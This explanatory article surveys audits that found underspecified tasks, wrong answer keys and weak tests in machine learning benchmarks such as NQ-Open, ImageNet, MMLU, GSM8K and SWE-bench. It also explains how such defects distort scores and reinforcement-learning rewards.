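# Audits that found underspecified tasks in machine learning benchmarks and training sets after release

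## What an underspecified task is and how authors check for one

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with a method for grading answers, that researchers use to compare models. A training set can have the same form, in which case the grades determine which of the model's attempts the training procedure encourages. The builders of these collections normally check the tasks before publishing them. In a *post hoc audit*, other researchers, or sometimes the builders themselves, recheck the published tasks one by one. Since 2020, such audits have repeatedly found *underspecified tasks*, whose statement and accompanying material allow several reasonable solutions but whose grader accepts only some of them.

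In an invented example, a club keeps a file of its members' surnames and ages: Adams, 31; Baker, 45; Clark, 31. The solver, a person or a model, receives the file and one instruction, the *task statement*: "write a script that sorts the records". A *hidden test*, which the solver never sees, runs the script and compares its output with a single list: Baker, Adams, Clark. This list is sorted by age, oldest first, and then by surname for members of the same age. The task's author has also written a *reference solution*, a script that produces exactly this list.

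If a solver sorts by surname and returns Adams, Baker, Clark, the records are sorted, as the statement asked, but the test rejects them because they are not oldest first. Oldest-first order is an *unstated requirement*, a condition the grader checks but neither the statement nor the accompanying material supplies. The rejected script is a *false negative*, a correct solution that the grader rejects. The opposite error is a *false positive*, a wrong solution that the grader accepts. If the test checked only the first line of output, a script that printed Baker's record and omitted the others would pass.

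The example adapts one from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to inspect tasks from 168 benchmarks.

### Four defects that audits count together

Audits often end with a single figure for the share of "broken" tasks, which can combine four different defects. The club's file can illustrate each one.

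1. An ambiguous statement. The statement says "sort by date", and each record holds a date of birth and a date of joining. The words fit both, and the test accepts one.
2. An unstated requirement. The statement says "sort by age, oldest first", and the test also looks for the result in a file named sorted.csv, which nothing in the task mentions.
3. A wrong reference answer. The statement is complete, but the reference solution compares ages as text, so that a member aged 9 lands above a member aged 45. The test expects that list and rejects every correct one.
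4. A test that accepts wrong work, such as the test that reads only the first line.

A task is underspecified when its statement is ambiguous or leaves out requirements. A clearly stated task can still be flawed if its reference answer is wrong or its test is weak. These problems need different repairs, and fixing one can worsen another. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a study of overly demanding tests in coding benchmarks, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) warn that loosening a strict test to accept other correct solutions can also let wrong ones through.

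The line between ambiguity and an unstated requirement is the hardest to draw. *Relic* (2026) gives examples from CooperBench, a benchmark in which coding agents add interacting features to existing software. One task statement allowed colons or hyphens as separators but didn't say whether an input could mix them, and the grader rejected mixtures. This counts as an ambiguity because several behaviours fit the published text. Another statement asked for error handling, but the grader accepted only the exact message "Editing failed". This counts as a definite defect because no reading of the statement yields those words. The two are classified on the principle that a builder may hide the test cases but not the requirements. If the stated task is to read JSON and CSV files, it is fair to test a program on a JSON file the solver has never seen, but not on a YAML file.

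Many unstated requirements take the form of *overly strict tests*, which enforce a single implementation detail and so reject other correct solutions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who write evaluation tasks, mentions a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests passed only if the script was at one particular path. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) uses the term "hidden naming contracts" for tests that call a function by a name found only in the reference solution, so a solver can fail despite writing a correct function with a sensible name.

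Some auditors divide the defects differently. Wang and colleagues use three categories: the instruction, the environment (for example, a task says to inspect the project's history with a tool that the machine lacks) and the evaluation. Their evaluation category includes wrong reference answers and tests that are too narrow or too broad. The sorted.csv task could go under instruction, because the statement omits the file name, or under evaluation, because the test is too narrow. Two audits could therefore find the same defects in every task and still publish different breakdowns.

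### Gaps that do no harm

In *TestJack*, a study of faulty grading in coding benchmarks, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that task authors routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer, and that the omission is harmless when author and reader share the background. Suppose the club's folder had also held last year's list, sorted oldest first. A careful solver would follow that pattern, so the task would be fair even with the same short statement. Common convention can also fill a gap. Most programmers asked to sort a column of numbers put the smallest first.

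Deciding where convention stops takes judgement, and auditors use different questions to decide. Wang and colleagues imagine giving only the task statement to five experienced developers in the field, and ask whether most could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. They record the answer as a *severity label*, which grades how badly a defect damages the task. A 0 means no defect, and applies to clear but very hard tasks as well as vague tasks whose expected approach is standard in the field. A 1 means that a competent developer can fill the gap with deliberate work, such as reading documentation, though some will settle on another reasonable interpretation. A 2 means that even an expert could not work out what is missing.

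Aggarwal and Hu use a stricter standard. They ask whether the tests would accept *every* reasonable correct fix from competent developers who work in the repository (the project's store of code) and have read the statement but not the tests or the original fix. Their scale runs from 1 to 4. A 2 is acceptable and means that the tests depend on details a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error or a pattern already present in the code. A 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message or an order. A 4 means that the tests check how the developer wrote the fix, including private functions or names that the statement never mentions.

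The choice between "most" and "every" affects how many tasks an audit counts as underspecified. If four of five developers happened to sort the club's members oldest first, the task would pass Wang and colleagues' question, with a minor mark against it at worst, but fail Aggarwal and Hu's.

Yao and colleagues use the tested models' behavior, rather than imagined readers, to judge whether an implied requirement can be inferred. They treat it as inferable unless more than half of the models skip it. This takes little effort and is repeatable, but it measures only behavior, and they concede that a model may understand a requirement and skip it because no test gives credit for it.

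### The usual checks, and what passes through them

Before release, a task normally goes through two automatic checks and one human check. The builder runs the reference solution and confirms that the grader accepts it. The builder also submits the unsolved state, such as an empty answer or the original faulty code, and confirms that the grader rejects it. Finally, the author rereads the task statement. This is *self-review*, the checking of tasks by the people who wrote or assembled them.

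The automatic checks are useful. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) studied the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, which includes 1,605 runs of reference solutions (*oracle runs*) and 1,309 runs of empty ones (*nop runs*). Among the 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed, the study found 14 whose own reference solution failed, so agents' results on those tasks gave no information about the models.

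All three checks can succeed on an underspecified task, as they do on the club's task. The author wants the members sorted by age, oldest first, and writes a script that does this. The script passes because its output matches the test's expected list. The unsorted file fails because it begins with Adams. The author then rereads "write a script that sorts the records" with the wanted list in mind and finds the sentence clear. A solver who sorts by surname still fails. The person who wrote the reference solution already knew the missing requirement, so its success doesn't show that someone without that knowledge could pass. All four of the defective variants listed earlier would pass the two automatic checks. For example, the script that misorders ages as text passes because the test's expected output contains the same mistake.

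Yao and colleagues supply a notation that makes the reason exact. Let B(T) be the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) the behaviour that the statement requires, whether openly or by implication, and B(G) the behaviour of the reference solution. A well-formed task satisfies

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The tests should check only what the statement requires, and the reference solution should do everything the statement requires, though it may do other things too. The club's task fails the first condition because the tests require "oldest first" and the statement doesn't, although the reference solution does it. The task with the wrong reference answer fails the second. Running the reference solution against the tests checks neither condition. It shows only whether the solution does what the tests require, which can be true even when both are inconsistent with the statement.

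Rereading is the only one of the three checks that looks at B(P), and it has a weakness of its own. Implied requirements depend on who is reading. Yao and colleagues write the set that the author intends as Bᵢᴬ(P) and the part that a reader can infer as Bᵢᴿ(P), and they locate underspecification in the difference:

Δ(P) = Bᵢᴬ(P) \ Bᵢᴿ(P).

A task's author may see nothing missing from the statement because they already know what behaviour the task requires, while a solver can't infer all of it from the same text. Yao and colleagues apply the set-difference formula to behaviour that no official test checks, so the gap doesn't affect a solver's score until an auditor adds a test. If the hidden tests do check that behaviour, the gap immediately produces false negatives, in which valid solutions are marked wrong.

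To find the gap, a check needs someone without the author's knowledge. In a *blind re-implementation*, a person or model that has seen neither the tests nor the reference solution solves the task from its statement alone. Anthropic's guide comes close to recommending this with its standard that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a solution and be able to pass the task themselves. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that independently written solutions would strengthen their evidence, because an oracle run, which tests only the reference solution, doesn't show whether the grader would accept other valid approaches. For 53 of the 78 unsolved tasks that survived their screening, the evidence was a single oracle run.

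Even a blind attempt may not show whether a task is underspecified. A second person might also happen to sort oldest first, and the task would look fair. Aggarwal and Hu note that one wrong solution that passes is enough to expose a weak test, whereas a solution that fails proves nothing by itself because it may be wrong. To call the failure a false negative, a reviewer must judge the solution against an informally worded task statement.

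Low pass rates are an easier warning sign to check, but a crude one. Anthropic's guide says that when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In the Terminal-Bench 3 record, submissions that reviewers rejected as ambiguous or underspecified had an average pass rate of 17%, against 64% for those rejected as too easy. But submissions that were too hard, or whose tests were overfitted to one solution, averaged 10%, so a low pass rate doesn't distinguish unclear tasks from hard ones. The screening that 78 of 125 unsolved tasks survived looked for broken reference solutions, infrastructure failures and ways of cheating the grader. It could have missed unstated requirements, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice.

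### What a false negative costs

A false negative in a benchmark, where a correct solution is marked as failed, lowers the solver's score. If 10 of 100 tasks reject every reasonable solution, a perfect solver scores 90, and the missing ten points look like a lack of ability. When a task description leaves out information, grading errors tend to be false negatives. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), three engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from an automated grader of coding tasks and judged five of them wrong. All five were fail verdicts on tasks whose descriptions omitted details of the accepted code change. The sample is small, and the engineers rated another 13 verdicts as arguable, mostly for the same reason.

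In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely, so grading affects what the model learns. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model tries each task several times and training compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the club's task, where the tests expect sorting by age. If all eight sort by surname, they all earn 0, so training has no difference to learn from and the computation is wasted. If two happen to sort by age, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes those two more likely because they scored above the average, and makes the other six less likely even though they are equally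 correct.

Zhang and colleagues found such a group in a task from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The task was to add a deprecation warning for one way of passing in JSON text, but the statement didn't specify the wording. The hidden test required the exact sentence used in the project. All eight attempts added a warning. The two that reproduced the project's sentence got the reward, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore favoured reciting that sentence over completing the task as described. False positives also do harm, because they reward incorrect work.

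### Written tasks and mined tasks

A *written task*, such as those in Terminal-Bench, is one that somebody wrote as a test item, along with a statement, a grader and a reference solution. A *mined task* comes from existing material that nobody wrote as a test item. SWE-bench, the best-known mined benchmark, takes public reports of software problems (GitHub issues) and grades solutions with the tests from the code changes that fixed those problems.

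Mined tasks can have unstated requirements because the person who reports a problem is writing to the project's maintainers, and the developer who fixes it adds tests to confirm that particular fix. Aggarwal and Hu give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue reported that a date-selection widget crashed when a request supplied an enormous year, month or day. The test requires the widget to return exactly the string "0-0-0", but for other impossible dates the widget already returns whatever the user typed. A developer who extends that behavior to enormous years fixes the crash but fails the test. The test was a reasonable check on the project's own fix, but it became unfair when somebody used it to grade people who had read only the issue.

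Defects in written and mined tasks therefore provide different evidence about whether authors can find gaps in their own writing. When an audit finds an unstated requirement in a written task, the author knew the requirement, reread the statement and still missed the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that specialists are especially prone to this because they take essential context for granted, but they did not measure it. In a mined task, the reporter could not have stated what the tests would require, because the developer usually had not written them yet. The people who assembled the benchmark were checking text and tests that others had written, so a defect they missed is a failure of screening and little evidence about how well authors review their own work. Some collections, such as SWE-Bench Pro, add human-written requirements to mined tasks, so a gap there may come from the original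 developers or from whoever wrote the additions.

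## Re-annotated question and image sets, 2020 to early 2025

The 2020 audits covered simpler tasks than coding problems. In a question set, the task statement is a question, and the grader compares the solver's answer with a stored reference answer, the *key*. In an image set, the statement is a photograph, the solver picks a name from a fixed list, and the key is one name on that list. Published error rates for these sets also usually combine underspecified items with clear items whose key is wrong, but most of the audits give enough detail to separate the two.

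### Search queries with several answers

Natural Questions pairs queries that people typed into Google with answers that annotators found in Wikipedia. In the NQ-Open version, the solver gets only the query and must return a short answer. The queries are mined tasks, since the people who typed them wanted information and had no answer key in mind.

The original annotators worked from a Wikipedia page that the search engine had supplied. One person answered each query in the training and development sets, and five answered each query in the test set. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) compared the five answers in pairs and found that the text matched only 49.2% of the time.

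Min and colleagues then had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, re-annotate 14,042 of the queries. A worker searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. If there were several, the worker also revised the query slightly for each one so that only that answer fitted. In the development and test parts, two workers did this independently, and a third checked and combined their answers unless they already matched. In the training part, one worker annotated each query and nobody checked the answers.

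The workers found more than one answer for about half of the 2,002 development queries and for 56% of the 2,004 test queries. One query asks in which season two characters "get married in grey's anatomy", a television drama. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, which could mean its London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release to cinemas twelve days later.

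A reader who doesn't know these facts would see nothing wrong with the wording. Min and colleagues report that many of the ambiguities become visible only after some reading on Wikipedia. They trained a classifier to spot ambiguous questions from the text alone, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. Their workers made mistakes even though they searched. For 24% of the development questions, one of the two workers had overlooked a valid answer or included an invalid one. Rereading a question without searching would probably miss many of these ambiguities.

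Wrong answer keys were less common. The NQ-Open answer was missing from the new list for 29.4% of the development queries. Min and colleagues looked at 50 of these cases and judged the original answer wrong in 13. Most of the others differed in the exact words marked as the answer, the amount of detail or the date assumed. If the same proportion holds for all the queries with a missing answer, about 8% of the development queries have a wrong key, though a sample of 50 makes that figure very approximate.

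The ambiguity probably lowered scores. In a sample of 50 predictions, Min and colleagues' best model correctly answered 13 of the 20 queries that had a single answer (65%), while the leading models scored about 42% on all of NQ-Open. Twenty queries is a small sample, but marking valid answers wrong would produce a gap in this direction. Min and colleagues published their annotations as a new benchmark, in which the solver must give every answer and the version of the query it fits.

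### Photographs with several objects

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. Its builders searched the web for the name of a class and then asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each photograph contained that object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) contrasts this procedure, in which people validate one proposed label, with classification, in which they choose among alternatives. A worker who answers yes to "hammer" confirms that the label is correct, but not that it is the only correct one, because the worker isn't asked about other objects in the photograph, such as a screwdriver.

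In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge several candidate labels for each photograph. To generate the candidates, they chose six image classifiers that together proposed 97% of the labels that five experts had approved for a trial set of 256 photographs. They kept the original label without a human check where all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 photographs to check. Five raters saw each of these with up to eight candidates at a time and judged whether each candidate object was present. A statistical method then combined their judgments, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more errors. The final set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163 photographs because they had no accepted label.

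One photograph originally labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit, so any of these would be a correct answer. The list of classes also creates some ambiguities because it contains both "sunglass" and "sunglasses". About 29% of the re-annotated photographs had several objects or a class with a synonym. Other original labels were plainly wrong, such as "quill" for a feather boa. The original label was among the accepted new labels for 90% of the photographs, so by this measure about 10% of the original labels were wrong. The raters also made errors, particularly with similar kinds of animal, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as an extra vote for these animals.

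The relabelling also showed how models handle photographs with several correct labels. Photographs in the class "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that named one of the correct objects at random would match the benchmark's label about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. The training photographs came from the same procedure, so these models had evidently learned which object the benchmark's makers tend to label, and this raised their scores.

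Faulty labels also affected training. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of training photographs whose original label differed from the prediction of a strong model that had not been trained on them. In the longest training runs, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image model, from 81.6% to 83.3% on the new labels. The experiment doesn't separate wrong labels from photographs with several objects, because the prediction could differ from the original label in either case.

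### Flagged items and random items

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) extended the search to ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. The original builders had checked these in very different ways. People had filtered the photographs in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256 by hand. Three people had rated each sound clip in AudioSet, and its builders' own spot checks had already found errors. Other datasets took their labels from how the data was produced. IMDB labels a film review positive or negative based on the reviewer's score, and QuickDraw labels a doodle with the word that a game had asked the player to draw.

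Checking every item would have cost too much, so Northcutt and colleagues used models to select items to recheck. Their method, *confident learning*, uses a model's predictions for items outside its training data. It looks for items where the model's probability for a class other than the key is at least as high as its average for items whose key is that class. From these cases it estimates how many keys are wrong, and it flags that many items, starting with those where another class's probability most exceeds the key's. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. They chose between the key, the model's label, both and neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the key.

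By this count, the ten sets averaged at least 3.3% errors, from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw. In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, 6% of the whole set, among 5,440 flagged photographs. For 1,428 of these errors, a majority preferred the model's label to the original, and for another 293 a majority saw neither object, so these 1,721 original labels look wrong. In 597 photographs a majority saw both objects, and for the remaining 598 there was no majority, so up to 1,195 may have had no single right answer.

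The proportions were different for the IMDB film reviews, where the workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 confirmed errors. This is probably because the answer key is based on the reviewer's score, which isn't shown with the review and can't always be inferred from the text. ImageNet's class names are also ambiguous, since "crane" names two separate classes, one for the bird and one for the lifting machine.

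Checking the items on which a model disagrees with the answer key is a good way to find errors. The number of faulty items found this way is a poor basis for an error rate, however, because the auditor does not check the other items and the total is therefore only a minimum. In a random sample, every item has a known chance of selection, so the share of faulty items in the sample estimates the share in the whole set, subject to sampling error and reviewers' mistakes.

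Northcutt and colleagues measured the difference. The three authors and an experienced labeller reviewed a random flagged photograph from each ImageNet class that had one, 934 in all, and a random unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. They didn't know which were which. They found errors in 41% of the flagged photographs and in 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged photographs make up 89% of the set, so the errors among them add about 14 percentage points to the 6% already confirmed:

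0.06 + 0.89 × 0.16 ≈ 0.20

The estimate for ImageNet thus rose from 6% to about 20%.

The errors that the method missed were also more likely to involve ambiguous photographs. Both objects were present in 91 of the 160 faulty photographs that it had not flagged (57%), compared with 122 of the 386 that it had (32%). An audit based on the models' disagreements will therefore tend to undercount ambiguous items in particular. This may be because models learn which of several objects the key lists, as they did with the desktop computers, which leaves no disagreement to detect.

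Weighting the experts' counts by group size gives an estimate that about 9.5% of photographs have two correct labels and about 9% have a wrong benchmark label. The second figure is close to the 10% implied by Beyer and colleagues' relabelling. The two studies' results seemed far apart mainly because a photograph showing both objects counts as an error in one study, while its benchmark label counts as correct in the other.

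Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but it nearly reversed their order on the 1,428 photographs with a clear correction. On those photographs, NASNet-large fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that larger models reproduce systematic label errors more closely. They leave open how much of this comes from training and how much from developers choosing designs by their scores on the faulty labels.

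ImageNet is still heavily used, mostly with its 2012 labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had people and language models re-annotate the validation set together in repeated rounds. They estimated that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed no object from ImageNet's list of classes. The new labels raised the measured accuracy of models trained on labelled images by up to 1.2%, and that of language models that accept images by 5–6%. The language models may have gained more because they had learned little of ImageNet's labelling habits, which lowered their scores under the old labels. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can annotate a set of this size properly in one pass, because annotators discover errors and unclear definitions only while annotating.

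### Exam questions that lost their context

MMLU is a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from freely available online sources. The builders documented little about how they annotated the questions, so many of the errors are hard to trace.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 questions at random from each MMLU subject. 14 experts from among the authors reviewed all 5,700 questions, a collection now called MMLU-Redux. They checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key listed that option. They also searched for the original source of each question. Because professional law has 1,534 questions and college chemistry only 100, Gema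 and colleagues weighted each subject by its size, and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty.

| Defect | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| Several right answers | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
| No right answer among the options | 0.62% |

Questions that are unclear or have several right answers make up 4.45%, more than twice the 2.04% with a wrong answer key or no right option. Not all of the 4.45% are underspecified in the strict sense, since most of the unclear options come from copying errors, such as one option split into two.

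Some of the abstract algebra questions are ambiguous because the right answer depends on whether a *ring*, a system with an addition and a multiplication, must contain an element that acts like the number 1. The answer keys use a definition that doesn't require this element, while modern textbooks usually require it. The law and accounting questions generally depend on American rules without mentioning them. Their writers and intended readers shared a background, and the omission became a defect when the questions reached solvers elsewhere.

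Many other items were complete in their original source but lost necessary context when they were copied. One consists of a short argument that ends "Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible", followed by four options and no question. The source web page had told readers to name the fallacy in each passage, but the copied item omits that instruction. A biology item refers the reader to "question 15" for the details of a squirrel population. Several security studies questions use abbreviations that earlier questions in the same textbook chapter had explained. Anyone who tried to answer the squirrel question would have noticed the missing details without knowing any biology, which suggests that nobody attempted these items in their new form.

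Faulty questions affected scores more in some subjects than in others. Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions in 100, 33 of them with a wrong answer key. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology sample and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions. In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. A model should not be able to match a wrong answer key by reasoning, so Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of MMLU during training.

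Gema and colleagues also tried using 2024 language models to check the questions, with poor results. The setting that caught the most faulty questions (84%) also wrongly flagged so many others that its verdicts were of little use without a human reviewer.

### Faulty questions near the ceiling

A few per cent of faulty questions are tolerable when testing a weak model, but they can account for a large share of a strong model's failures. In a set of 100 questions with 3 faulty ones, a model that scores 60 has 40 failures, and the faulty questions can explain at most 3 of them, or 7.5%. A model that scores 96 has only 4 failures, so the faulty questions account for three quarters of them if it fails all 3, and a quarter if it fails just one.

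In general, let b be the share of faulty items in the set, f the fraction of those items that the model fails, and a the model's accuracy. The share of the model's failures that comes from faulty items is then

f × b / (1 − a).

The example rests on three assumptions. First, the 3% is the true rate for the whole set, not a minimum based on flagged items. Second, failing a faulty question is not a real mistake. This holds when the key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, but not when the key is too lenient. Third, the model fails at least one of the three faulty questions. If it matches the key on all three, none of its failures are due to faults in the benchmark.

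Once models reach 90–95% on a benchmark, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move on to a harder test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that blame is justified. Vendrow and colleagues set out to build "platinum" versions of fifteen older benchmarks, on which a perfect solver could score 100%. They gave all or part of each benchmark to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answer keys.

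Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 bad questions from the 3,062 in the fourteen text benchmarks and corrected the answer keys of 26, a ratio of about twelve to one. These counts are minimums because they did not review questions on which every model's answer matched the key. They note that an ambiguous question could go unreviewed if every model's answer followed the same interpretation as the key. In the fifteenth benchmark, VQA v2.0, which uses photographs, they removed 352 of 600 questions. One was "Does the baby have socks on?", about a picture compatible with both yes and no.

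Some of the removed questions contradict themselves, and others are ambiguous. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, begins with ten stalls of 20 cows each. A farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls", and the solver must work out how many cows are in eight of them. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls, and 176 if there are twenty that each held 20 cows.

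The share of bad questions depended heavily on how a benchmark's builders had made it. Programs had generated the three sets of logic puzzles, and only 9 of their 600 questions were bad. Vendrow and colleagues removed 86 of the 250 questions they sampled from SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the given passage cannot answer, to see whether a model will abstain. One worker had written such a question by changing "is" to "isn't", which produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

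On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, 30 of 300 items were faulty. The models averaged 18.8 failures before the revision and 4.3 after it, so faulty items caused 77% of the failures. On GSM8K, 27 of 300 items were faulty, and the average fell from 10.1 failures to 5.2, so faulty items caused 48%. The drop of about five failures on GSM8K means that a typical model had missed only about five of the 27 faulty items, an f of roughly 0.2. For SVAMP, f was roughly 0.5. Models match the answer key on many faulty questions, perhaps because they make the same assumption as the question's author or because they have seen the answer before.

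The other half of the GSM8K failures were the models' own mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues checked every remaining error by hand. At least one model had a perfect score on ten of the fifteen cleaned benchmarks, but every model still made mistakes on the other five, including GSM8K. Researchers who had blamed bad questions for models falling a few per cent short of a perfect score were partly right, but they had overlooked real mistakes in simple arithmetic and reading.

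Rechecked answer keys can also contain errors. MMLU-Redux included 100 of the high school mathematics questions that Vendrow and colleagues revised, and the two audits agreed on 99 of them. Vendrow and colleagues report that, on the other question, an expert working on MMLU-Redux had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on both GSM8K and MMLU, and some developers no longer reported GSM8K scores for new models. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor built partly from MMLU's questions, contained some of the same errors. Interest had moved to tests that models still failed, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

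## SWE-bench and the 2024 annotation that produced SWE-bench Verified

Until 2023, most coding benchmarks consisted of short, self-contained problems that a few lines of code could solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder set of 2,294 problems from real software projects. The best model in its main test, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. In 2024, OpenAI had developers review a large sample of the tasks and then discarded 68.3% of the sample.

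### From an issue to a task

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss their projects' code. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. The 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files became candidate tasks. For each task, the issue became the task statement, the pull request's changes to test files became the hidden tests, and its other changes became the reference solution. The solver receives the statement and the project's code as it stood before the pull request.

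A program then ran each candidate's tests twice, once on the old code and once with the reference solution in place. This sorts the useful tests into two groups:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. They check whether a solver has fixed the reported problem.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times. They check that the solver hasn't broken anything else.

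A solution counts only if it passes every test in both groups, so one unfair test is often enough to make a task unsolvable. Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidate tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or whose software would not install and run. These filters and one other left 2,294 tasks, a fifth of the candidates. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

These runs are the usual two automatic checks, which can't reveal an unstated requirement. Jimenez and colleagues did not recruit anyone to read the tasks. They describe a model's freedom to solve an issue differently from the original developer as a strength of SWE-bench, but the tests had to pass only for that developer's solution.

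Jimenez and colleagues did anticipate one kind of unstated requirement, in which a test calls a new function by a name the solver can't know. They note that such a task may be impossible even for a human developer. They therefore added a filter that removed every task whose tests produced an ImportError or an AttributeError when run on the old code. Python reports these errors when a program tries to use something that doesn't exist under the given name.

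The filter is easy to run and needs no human reader, but it detects only missing names. A test that checks a message for particular words produces neither error, so the filter misses it. The test runs on the old code and fails because the words are absent, as a fail-to-pass test should.

### The warning in scikit-learn-14520

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an underspecified task from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The library's TfidfVectorizer tool turns text documents into rows of numbers, and one of its methods accepts an option named "copy". A user noticed that the method ignored this option and always behaved as if it were switched off. The user's issue is under 40 words long, links to two lines of code, and ends with the question "Is there anything I am missing?"

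A solver must first decide whether this is a bug. If it is, the solver could reasonably make the method obey the option, remove the option, or keep it and warn users that it does nothing. The original developers chose the warning. The hidden test calls the method with the option switched on and requires a DeprecationWarning, Python's standard notice that a feature is going away. The warning must contain the words "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", followed by a sentence announcing its removal in version 0.24. The developers settled on this text in a pull request discussion that the solver can't see.

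A solver who makes the option work, as the issue seems to ask, fails the test, and so does one who guesses that a warning is wanted but words it differently. The issue statement is ambiguous and omits a requirement, and OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible. The task passed SWE-bench's filters because the tool, the method and the option all existed in the old code, so the test ran normally and failed only for lack of a warning.

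Other people had noticed such problems before OpenAI published its review. The SWE-bench website lists the rules for SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. They exclude tasks with statements of fewer than 40 words or tests that check error messages, which would exclude scikit-learn-14520. However, Lite was meant to make testing cheaper and to focus on self-contained bug fixes, and the full benchmark kept the excluded tasks. *Agentless* (2024) reports a manual classification of the Lite tasks, which still found issues that can be interpreted in several ways when the tests accept only some of those interpretations. It also found the opposite problem in 4.3% of the issues, where the text contains the exact solution. OpenAI's acknowledgements credit Tao Lin, who was not an author of SWE-bench or SWE-bench Verified, with having "initially pointed out many of these issues".

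### The annotation of August 2024

OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, to measure how well models do software work on their own. It identified three causes of false negatives: overly specific tests, underspecified issues, and testing environments in which a correct solution could fail. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives the operating system and the Python version as possible sources of environment problems. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team built a more reliable testing setup to deal with the environments, but people had to review the issues and tests.

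OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks themselves as an entrance test. Developers experienced in Python took the test and received detailed feedback, and 93 of them went on to review tasks. They were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know each one. OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random, and three developers labelled each task separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per developer. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur et al., 2025), a study of automatic labelling, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or 27 minutes per review.

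OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the steps of each review. The reviewer first became familiar with the original pull request and the relevant code. The reviewer then read the issue, without following links or reading the discussion below it, and graded it while imagining an experienced engineer who had the code but couldn't ask questions. Next, the reviewer studied the reference solution and the tests, and graded whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Each grade used one of four severity labels and needed a written explanation.

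| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "well-specified" | "perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | "some blanks to fill in", but a sensible interpretation exists | accept most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | "vague", with "room for ambiguity" | may miss "perfectly reasonable solutions" |
| 3 | "almost impossible to understand" without more information | "too narrow/broad", or aimed at something other than the issue |

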